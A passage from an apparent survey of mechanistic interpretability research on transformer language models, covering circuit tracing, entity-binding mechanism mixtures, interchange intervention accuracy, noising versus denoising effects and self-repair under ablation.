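1. Choose a head and two positions between which it attends strongly. In the experiments on name order, "strongly" meant at least 2.5 times the weight that evenly spread attention would give.
2. Split the residual stream at the position the head writes to into the outputs of all earlier components.
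3. Project each output onto each direction uₖ. Every combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their contribution to the attention weight and remove them, starting from the top, until the weight falls below the threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there.

The same procedure, with the directions vₖ, finds the signals at the positions the head reads from. ACC++ starts at the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards through the heads that sent the signals. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the circuits average 85 nodes and 154 edges.

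When an MLP layer sends a signal, ACC++ does not trace what caused the layer to produce it. The removal in step 4 also concerns only the attention weight. In a separate check, Franco and colleagues removed the signals from the running model, which changed its performance on the task far more than removing random signals did.

Researchers traced circuits for sentences in two name orders and 15 wordings, using only sentences the model got right, and grouped the circuits by how many edges and channels they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups by name order, with "Mary and John … John gave" in one and "John and Mary … John gave" in the other. Wording made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording. A researcher therefore can't tell from the prompts alone which ones a model will process with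 similar circuits.

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, appears in both groups, but the signals it receives are so different that their cosine similarity is negative. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model, given examples of the feature's activity, described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes first, it can't be the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 instead receives more general cues about repeated structure. These descriptions are tentative, since only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted them significantly better than it fitted random text.

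A search that treats each edge as a single unit would miss most of this. In Rai and colleagues' results, GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-first sentences scores 0.55 on sentences with the indirect object first, and the circuit found on those sentences scores only slightly higher, at 0.59.

However, a single mechanism in GPT-2 small could also explain the negative cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues had already found that the S-inhibition heads signal the position of the repeated name, which changes when the two names swap places. If one mechanism encodes "first" and "second" as opposite values of the same signal, the cosine similarity will be negative even though the model doesn't switch mechanisms. The traces for the two name orders also differ in the kinds of cue that reach head 9.9, which counts against this explanation, but that evidence rests largely on the machine-written descriptions.

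### The same heads in four languages

Translation changes the input more than name order does. Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used much the same components in every language. The circuits grouped first by name order, regardless of language, so some signals must be common to all four languages. Within each name order they grouped by language, so the shared heads also carry language-specific signals.

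Related languages had more similar circuits, and those for Spanish and Portuguese mixed the most. Across language pairs, the distance between circuits correlated with syntactic distance (r = 0.83) and with distance in the language family tree (r = 0.88). The correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B (0.80 and 0.84). Four languages make only six pairs, so these correlations are suggestive at best.

Counting heads would show almost complete reuse across these languages, while counting signals would show partial reuse. Partial reuse of signals may not mean that the mechanisms differ, because the model might carry out the same step in French and Spanish but encode the intermediate result differently.

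### What could select the mechanism

If a model switches between mechanisms, something inside it has to determine which one runs. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) propose that instructions determine this. They gave OLMo-2 models the same word under different instructions, such as an adjective with a request for either its comparative or its antonym. They saved the residual stream at the last token of the instruction and inserted it into a run where a filler token had replaced the instruction. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking. The researchers call the saved states instruction vectors, and a linear probe identified the instructed task from them with over 98% accuracy.

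Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced paths from the end of the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. They approximated every non-linear step with a linear map that is exact for the current input, and followed each head only to the position it attended to most. They kept the paths that placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens. For comparatives, antonyms and the colours of animals, nearly the same heads were active in layers 0 to 3, but the active heads in later layers differed between tasks. They conclude that shared early components build the instruction vector, which then acts as a "circuit selector". They also report that models without instruction tuning build such vectors but don't use them to select a circuit.

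This would explain why half the components might reappear on a new task, since all the tasks share the early half. The patching experiment shows that the vector affects the answer, and the path tracing, which involved no intervention, shows that later heads differ between tasks. Neither shows that the vector causes this difference. Testing that would require swapping the vectors of two tasks and checking whether the later heads change accordingly.

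A model could select between pathways and still use a shared part to varying degrees. If the task-describing heads that Yang and colleagues studied also select the later pathway, their signal may vary smoothly in strength while the model switches from one later pathway to another.

Arithmetic may not need a central selector. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025), cited by Rai and colleagues, found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general algorithm. If one heuristic applies only when a number lies in a certain range, two sums that look alike to a researcher could activate different sets of heuristics because their numbers differ.

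The addition variants in the transfer test would not reveal this kind of switching, because they changed the phrasing or the number of terms but drew the numbers from a fixed range. A circuit averaged over 600 such sums could contain most of the heuristics whatever the phrasing, and would therefore transfer well. A better test would compare circuits for different ranges of numbers.

### A recovery of one half under switching

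Suppose that patching the name movers gives an average recovery of 0.5 on a new set of prompts. Let p be the share of these prompts on which the model still uses the original mechanism, where recovery is complete. On the rest it uses another mechanism, and patching the parts that the two share gives a recovery of r. Then

average recovery = p + (1 − p)r

If the mechanisms share no parts that matter, r is 0 and p is 0.5, so the model uses the original mechanism on half the prompts. If the shared parts recover 0.2 on their own, p is only 0.375. If they recover 0.5, p is 0, so the model never uses the original mechanism, even though every prompt shows a recovery of 0.5.

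The clean logit difference helps to separate this case from graded use. Under graded use, the difference should fall from 4 to about 2. If the model switches mechanisms instead, the other mechanism can produce the full difference alone, so it can stay at 4. Amplifying or ablating the parts that belong only to the original mechanism should then have little effect on the answer.

Searching for a circuit on the new prompts should also find one that is highly faithful on them but clearly less faithful on the original prompts, while the original circuit should be less faithful on the new prompts. If the new circuit is equally faithful on both sets, the more likely explanation is a larger mechanism that contains the original.

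## The view that several mechanisms act together on the same input

When several mechanisms act together, each accounts for only part of the effect even when it works normally. The most detailed case is entity binding, the task on which Qwen seemed to switch mechanisms at the last box in a list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that language models use three mechanisms for this task, in proportions that depend on the position in the list.

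### Three ways to find an entry in a list

Their prompts list groups of two or three entities, as in "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and then ask a question such as "What does Tim love?" The model could find "tea" in three ways:

- The positional mechanism determines that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the item from the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains "Tim" and retrieves the item bound to that name.
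- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the word "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already found.

Models need something like the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, the vector at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model retrieves when it processes "tea" in the question.

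Earlier studies of lists with two or three groups had explained the models' answers with the positional mechanism alone.

### One patch, three predictions

In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the output doesn't show which of them the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt that rearranges the entities: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They saved the residual stream at the last token of this prompt and inserted it into the run on the original prompt, which asks about Tim. This is an interchange intervention, a patch between two inputs whose result researchers compare with a stated algorithm's prediction.

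| What the model takes from the patch | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|
| Positional: look in the second group | jam |
| Lexical: look for Ann's group | ale |
| Reflexive: follow the pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing | tea |

They patched at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, where the vector should contain what the model needs to find the answer but not the answer itself. But "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have copied a finished answer. To check this, they replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't occur in the original list. The patch no longer produced the second prompt's answer, but a patch one layer later produced "cod". The earlier vector must therefore contain a pointer, which doesn't work if the word it points to is missing.

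The main experiments used lists of 20 groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and two of these models on all ten tasks. The positional mechanism determines nearly all the answers when it points to the beginning or end of the list but explains only about 20% of them when it points to the middle, so its share plotted against position is U-shaped. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a 2026 paper on testing such accounts, reproduced the U-shape in the smallest Gemma model.

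Many of the unexplained answers in the middle come from groups close to the one the positional mechanism points to, so the positional signal there is still present but blurred. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each point to a single group, and how much each contributes depends on where the answer is within its group. The reflexive mechanism matters more when the answer comes first, the lexical mechanism matters more when it comes last, and both contribute when it is in between.

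The positional mechanism also loses influence in the middle of the list as lists grow from three groups to 20. This trend remained when the researchers added filler sentences to the shorter lists to make all the lists equally long, so it depends mainly on the number of groups. Someone who established the mechanism on three groups and then tested it on 20 would find it only partly active.

The 20% measures how often the model's answer follows the positional signal when the patch makes the other two signals conflict with it. It does not measure how much the positional mechanism contributes in an ordinary run. There the three signals agree, and even a signal too weak to determine the answer when they conflict can add to the score of the right answer.

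The U-shape also does not explain the apparent switch in Qwen, where the circuit for the first box failed on the eighth. If both ends of a list rely on the positional mechanism, that circuit should have transferred better to the last box than to the middle ones.

### Writing the mixture as an equation

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested whether a simple sum of the three signals could reproduce the model's choices after a patch. They give the entity in group i the score

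Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the other two mechanisms each raise the score of one group only. The w terms are weights fitted to data. For the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, they can differ from one position to another. The width of the bell curve also depends on position:

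σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups and α, β and γ are fitted. The fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

With 20 groups, there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. For each combination, the researchers made 150 patches and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the equation to 70% of these averages and divided the rest between validation and testing.

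The equation's predictions have a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.95 to the model's next-token distribution. This score measures how close two probability distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't mean that the equation predicts 95% of the answers. A baseline that gives every group the same probability scores 0.50 on average.

The researchers also removed terms from the equation to see how much each contributes. These are the results for the smallest Gemma model on a task about musicians, their genres and their instruments:

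| Terms in the equation | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical term only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive term only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
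| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The positional term is necessary wherever the answer appears. The lexical term is unnecessary when the answer comes first in its group, and the reflexive term is almost unnecessary when the answer comes last. "Exact position only" represents the older view that the model simply retrieves the entity at the right position, and on average it does slightly worse than equal probabilities. It does poorly largely because it ignores the blur, since a blurred positional term alone raises the average from 0.44 to 0.76. Adding the other two mechanisms raises it to 0.95.

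The proportions also change with the prompt. As the researchers inserted more filler text between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional signal became more diffuse. Prompt format may matter even more. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found a similarly diffuse effect when a prompt removed an object from a box, since the removal also affected the model's scores for unrelated boxes. This effect largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples. A model could therefore mix mechanisms on one prompt format and switch to a different mechanism on another.

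### A mixture or an average?

A good fit doesn't prove that the mechanisms act together on a single prompt, because each of the 8,000 distributions averages 150 patched runs. Suppose the average gives "jam" and "ale" a probability of one half each. The model may have split the probability about evenly between them in every run, as mixing predicts. Or it may have used the positional mechanism in 75 runs and the lexical mechanism in the other 75, giving nearly all the probability to one word each time.

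Another experiment on Gemma favours mixing over switching. Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged the prompts so that the positional mechanism pointed to the same entity as the lexical or the reflexive one, and the model consistently chose that entity. If the model had been switching, it would still have relied on the positional mechanism alone for some prompts, and that mechanism's blur should have produced some answers from neighbouring groups. The sharper signal seems to have corrected the blurred one on the same prompt.

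The signals also influence one another. When the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby groups, the lexical contribution grows and the positional one shrinks. When the lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to nearby groups, the reflexive signal suppresses the lexical one. The equation fits well without terms for these interactions, which suggests that they have little effect on the averaged probabilities.

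### Interchange intervention accuracy

The same ambiguity arises whenever an algorithm explains some patches but not others. The usual score for this is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = patches after which the network gives the algorithm's predicted answer / all patches

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied it to a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The network gets every sum right, but that doesn't show how it adds. One possible algorithm adds the first two numbers, stores the result and then adds the third. For 4 + 2 + 8 it stores 6, and for 3 + 9 + 7 it stores 12. If a researcher transfers the stored value from the second sum to the first, the algorithm predicts 12 + 8 = 20. The patch counts as a success if the network also answers 20. (The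 paper's own illustration mistakenly adds 3 and 9 to 11 and arrives at 19.)

To do this in the network, the researcher must know where it stores the value. Pîslar and colleagues trained a search procedure to find 256 directions in the residual stream that produce the predicted answer when patched. Such a search could also create a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

They tested seven algorithms at each layer. Three each store one of the numbers X, Y and Z, three each store the sum of two of them, and one stores the sum of all three.

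- Up to layer 4, the network still represents X, Y and Z separately, and the algorithms that store a single number are accurate.
- Between layers 4 and 11, all the algorithms except the one that stores the total have intermediate accuracy. The best are the one that stores X + Y and the one that stores Z.
- At layer 11, only the algorithm that stores the total still works.

The algorithm that stores the total is perfectly accurate at every layer, but it is trivial, because replacing all of the network's information about the total also replaces the answer.

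A single mechanism can produce intermediate scores for two algorithms. A network that has added X and Y but not yet Z holds both X + Y and Z, so the two best algorithms describe the same stage of one calculation. This doesn't explain why neither algorithm works on every patch.

### Assigning each input to one algorithm

Pîslar and colleagues infer that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. At layer 7, for example, it may already have added X and Y in some sums but not in others. They describe this with a combined causal model, which assigns each input to exactly one algorithm. Such a model could add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and compute the total directly when X is larger.

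The researchers don't choose such rules by hand. They build the combined model from the patching results:

1. For each algorithm, patch between every pair of the 1,000 possible sums in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both patches succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Set a minimum accuracy, such as 0.9.
3. For each algorithm, collect as many inputs as possible while keeping the average score among them at or above this minimum, starting with the inputs that succeed in the most pairs.
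4. Assign the largest collection to its algorithm, and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.
5. Leave any inputs that no algorithm explains well enough to the trivial algorithm.

The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. Raising the minimum accuracy generally lowers the strength, because more inputs are assigned to the trivial algorithm.

On the sums, combined models explained more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum accuracy was 0.9 or higher, but not when it was 0.8. The second task was to evaluate logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When perfect accuracy was required, single algorithms explained at most about half the inputs, while one combined model explained 75% and another 88%. When the minimum was 0.8, a single algorithm explained every input.

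These gains are weaker evidence for switching than they appear. Adding a second algorithm can only increase the number of inputs explained, so a combined model will never do worse than the first algorithm alone. The procedure also uses the same patching results to select inputs and to calculate accuracy. A convincing test would use some property of a new input to predict which algorithm applies to it.

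For entity binding in lists of ten groups, *Bucketing the Good Apples* found a simple rule that separates the first three groups and the last one from the rest. The positional account reaches an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90% on the inputs selected by this rule. But the rule only identifies where this account works. On the remaining inputs, the model could use a different mechanism, or the same one together with others, as the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest.

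### What an accuracy of 70% leaves open

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or completely misleading. Under switching, a patch should work only if both inputs use the algorithm, apart from lucky hits. If a share s of the inputs uses it, then

IIA ≈ s²

and an accuracy of 70% means that about 84% of the inputs use the algorithm, because 0.84² ≈ 0.71. Under mixing, all of them may use it. IIA counts only the final answer, so a patch fails whenever competing signals outweigh the patched one, even by a narrow margin.

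Two further measurements can separate these cases. The first is which pairs of inputs give successful patches. If the model switches between mechanisms, patches should succeed within a fixed set of inputs and fail between that set and the rest. The second is the logit of each mechanism's predicted answer on each single patch. If the model switches, only one logit should rise per patch, for example the logit for "jam" on some prompts and for "ale" on others. If the mechanisms mix, both should rise on the same prompt, including the logit for the answer the model doesn't give.

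Average recovery is just as ambiguous. Restoring both mechanisms together doesn't help, because recovery is then 1 whether the model mixes them or switches between them. Here too, only the scores for individual prompts distinguish the two cases.

### Adding up evidence in factual recall

The idea that language models add up several mechanisms goes back to work on how they recall facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Some attention heads attend to the subject, "Colosseum", and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to the relation, "country of", and promote many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". Both kinds of head therefore promote "Italy". Mixed heads perform both functions, and MLP layers promote many answers that fit the relation.

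The researchers call a computation additive if it meets three conditions:

- Several components independently raise the logit of the right answer.
- Their effects on the other possible answers differ.
- Together they favour the right answer, even if no single component ranks it first.

A toy example is a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the network always subtracts 1.5. The score is above zero only for multiples of 6, though neither part tests for divisibility by 6.

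The second condition matters most, because components add their outputs to the residual stream whatever they compute. The evidence for this condition comes from a small, handwritten dataset and mostly concerns the components' direct effects on the logits.

A component can also be active without helping the model answer correctly. Subject heads extract the same facts whatever relation the prompt is about, so on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". How much a mechanism seems to contribute also depends on the metric. When the metric is the logit of "Italy" minus that of "Spain", the relation heads' effects largely cancel out, and the subject heads seem to account for nearly all of the effect. Chughtai and colleagues make the same point about indirect object identification, where subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" hides whatever makes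 the model predict a name at all.

Mechanisms that act together can also oppose each other. When a question has several right answers, models first promote all of them and then suppress those they have already given, according to *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025).

The clearest evidence that several mechanisms act together on a single input comes from facts that change over time. The correct continuation of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but if the year is 2020, it is "Juventus". Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found that information about the year reaches the answer by two routes in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one, the model combines the year with the subject's name, and the result passes to the last position. In the other, information about the year passes directly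 to the last position, and later MLP layers turn it into a preference for the right answer.

They blocked attention to the year from every later position except those being tested, then measured how far each route raised the right answer's logit above that of an answer for another year. In three models, the gains from each route alone summed to within 5% of the gain with both routes open. In the fourth, the sum fell 7% short, a small but statistically significant difference.

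The gains also added up on individual prompts. The sum of the two routes' separate gains typically differed from their joint gain by 0.05 to 0.07 logits, while the joint gain was typically 0.34 to 0.81. Of the prompts on which at least one route helped, both helped on 73 to 82%. With stricter thresholds for helping, of 0.1 to 0.3 logits, this fell to 42 to 66%, so a substantial minority of prompts may depend mainly on one route. Weakening the route through the subject didn't strengthen the direct route, which distinguishes these routes from the name movers and their backups.

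The balance between the two routes depends on the question. Transferring only the signal that the last position reads directly from the year, along with its effect through the MLP layers, gave a recovery of 0.43 to 0.68 for questions about sports teams but only 0.16 to 0.23 for questions about positions held. The other route contributes more on questions about positions held, so a researcher who had studied the direct route on sports teams could mistake the lower figure for a failing mechanism.

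It is less certain whether the two routes are two mechanisms. Both start from the same year and favour the same answer, so they could be two paths for one signal. To test this for the route through the subject, Niwa and colleagues estimated the average change that a different year makes to other subjects' vectors. Adding this average change to a subject's vector reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect of the subject's actual vector for that year. This route therefore mostly carries information about what was true of that subject in that year, whereas the direct route carries a signal that favours an answer only after the later MLP layers have processed it.

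## The view that the score reflects the rest of the network and the method

An intermediate score also depends on what the rest of the network is doing and on the value the researcher patches in. Head 9.9, the name mover in GPT-2 small, is an extreme case. Patching its clean activation into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, but patching its corrupted activation into the clean run lowers it by only 0.29. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for the same 1,000 pairs of prompts, so the head can't have been more active in one experiment than in the other.

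### Four runs of the model

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, M the component under study and Y the score, for example the logit difference. M(a) is the component's activation on the clean prompt. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the scores of the two ordinary runs. Y(a′, M(a)) is the score on the corrupted prompt when M is given its activation from the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the score with the two prompts swapped.

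| | M has its clean activation | M has its corrupted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on the clean prompt | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Model runs on the corrupted prompt | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) |

Denoising compares the two runs in the bottom row. It measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Noising compares the two runs in the top row. It measures the natural indirect effect:

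NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Both measure how much the score gains when M changes from its corrupted to its clean activation. They would be equal if that gain did not depend on the rest of the model. The difference between them is the interaction effect:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Noising therefore measures PIE + INT. If INT is positive, M contributes more when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt. If it is negative, M contributes less. (The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, where some authors use "natural indirect effect" for the quantity called PIE here.)

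Three invented cases show how far the two measures can diverge. In each, the clean score is 4 and the corrupted score is 0.

| Case | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either M or another pathway is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| In between | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The first two cases are the toy circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda. In each, a component has the full effect under one method and no effect under the other. In the third case, the recovery, which is PIE divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, is 0.25. Noising removes 2.5 of the 4 points, or 0.63 of the gap. A researcher could therefore report that M is a quarter active or nearly two-thirds active, depending on the method.

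Neither figure is the true share. Running only the rest of the model on the clean prompt raises the score by Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) = 1.5, and running only M on it raises the score by 1. The remaining 1.5 points appear only when both run on the clean prompt, so they can't be credited to either one.

### How distant prompts change the score

Interactions arise because a patch changes only one component, while the residual stream carries other information past it. Later layers then apply non-linear functions to the sum of that information and the component's output. If the later layers were linear, apart from a constant, the interaction would be zero, and it is zero in most transformers that researchers compile from hand-written programs.

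Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between M's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B is the corresponding difference for everything that bypasses M. H̄ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the score between the four runs. The interaction is therefore limited by how much the activations differ between the two prompts, so similar prompts allow only a small interaction.

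This matters for comparisons between sets of prompts. In an invented model, the score is z + z², where z is the sum of two inputs, one from M and one from another route. Both inputs are 0 on the corrupted prompt and d on the clean prompt.

| Distance d | Clean score | Score with one input restored | Recovery | Share lost when one input is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 46% | 54% |
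| 1 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 67% |

M supplies half of z in both rows. Its recovery falls from 46% to 33% only because the prompts in the second pair differ more from each other. A researcher who found a mechanism with closely matched prompts and then tested it on loosely matched ones could mistake this drop for weaker use of the mechanism. Noising would instead suggest that the model relies on M more.

In real models, the two methods agree when the prompts are close but often disagree otherwise. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by each measure and correlated the rankings.

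| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Year completion, first year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
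| Year completion, first year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The second and fourth rows use the same task and model and differ only in the design of the corrupted prompt. But unrelated names both increase the distance and remove the repetition, so parts of the circuit have nothing to detect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues varied distance more directly for six heads by moving each head's patched activation in small steps from its clean to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. However, they measured the distance between two activations of one head, and nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with a series of increasingly different prompts.

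### Patching several components at once

When a researcher patches two components together, their effects may not add up. For components A and B,

effect of corrupting both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

The last term, the cross-interaction, is the change in either component's effect once the other is corrupted. On the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, ablating MLP layer 1 reduces performance by 0.374 logits, and ablating MLP layer 2 reduces it by 0.517. Ablating both reduces it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The layers' functions partly overlap, so each matters more when the other is missing.

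A larger set of components has a term of this kind for every subset of two or more. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit therefore have over 67 million such terms, and patching one head at a time cannot measure any of them.

Heads outside a circuit can have a large combined effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 heads of the circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they corrupted all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Corrupting the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 if the circuit was corrupted. These heads therefore help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. The reversal also occurred on individual prompts, with 860 of the 1,000 pairs losing less when all the heads were corrupted than when only the circuit was.

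The same effect can change faithfulness scores, because they are measured by ablating everything outside a circuit at once. A faithfulness of 0.5 on new prompts could result from a change in how the heads outside the circuit interact, even if the circuit works as before.

### Self-repair

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small were the first known example of self-repair, in which other components make up for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported it on a larger scale in Chinchilla 7B, where ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

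Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. They then ablated the head and defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

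If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation score is then 40% of the head's direct effect, even though the head was working normally.

Many later-layer heads in several model families showed self-repair. The amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. So no fixed correction could convert an ablation score into a head's contribution.

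#### Repair without a replacement

Part of this effect needs no other component to take over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division enlarges whatever remains. For a head in the last layer,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

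where S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A change of only 2% in the factor has hidden more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough. The share depends on the experiment. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026, a preprint from the company Lexsi Labs). They swapped the activations of one or two neurons between nearly identical prompts, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

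A later component that opposes an earlier one can also produce apparent repair. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has replaced the head.

#### Backup heads or released opposition

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so some of the repair depends on the backups' response. Normalization explains little of the backups' increased effect, about 80% of which remained when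 the researchers held the normalization factors constant.

But the eight heads do not all behave like reserves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the effect of corrupting each head grew when the name movers were also corrupted. For three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, the effect hardly changed. The growth across all eight heads totals 1.06 logits, close to the 1.11 increase that Gong and colleagues found with a different measure. More than half of the 1.06 comes from head 11.2, which pushes the output towards the wrong name in the intact model and towards the right name when the name movers are corrupted.

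Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of existing opposition. They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had an otherwise identical partner with the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement towards their values on its partner, and measured how the contributions of later units changed.

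If a unit were a reserve that switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution should have stayed flat and then risen. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

E is what the unit contributes to the right answer. The dose λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the neurons carry no information about truth, and −1 when they carry the partner's signal. A unit with a negative slope γ opposes the signal, and its opposition shrinks as the signal weakens. Of 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted E at two doses in between, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

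Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion that oppose the signal may not hold for the rest of the network. They also studied only one task in detail, but in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect-object heads they could test also followed a line, all with negative slopes.

Other evidence also points to a gradual but complex response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time made the backup response grow and nearly eliminated the suppression from heads that normally inhibit copying. But cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the backup response, so the backup heads must react to something that reaches them indirectly.

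Whichever account is right, the same head can get a lower ablation score on one set of prompts than on another because later components compensate more for its removal.

### The value that replaces the activation

An ablation usually replaces a value with zero, its average (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resample ablation). Optimal ablation instead uses a constant trained to damage the model's predictions as little as possible.

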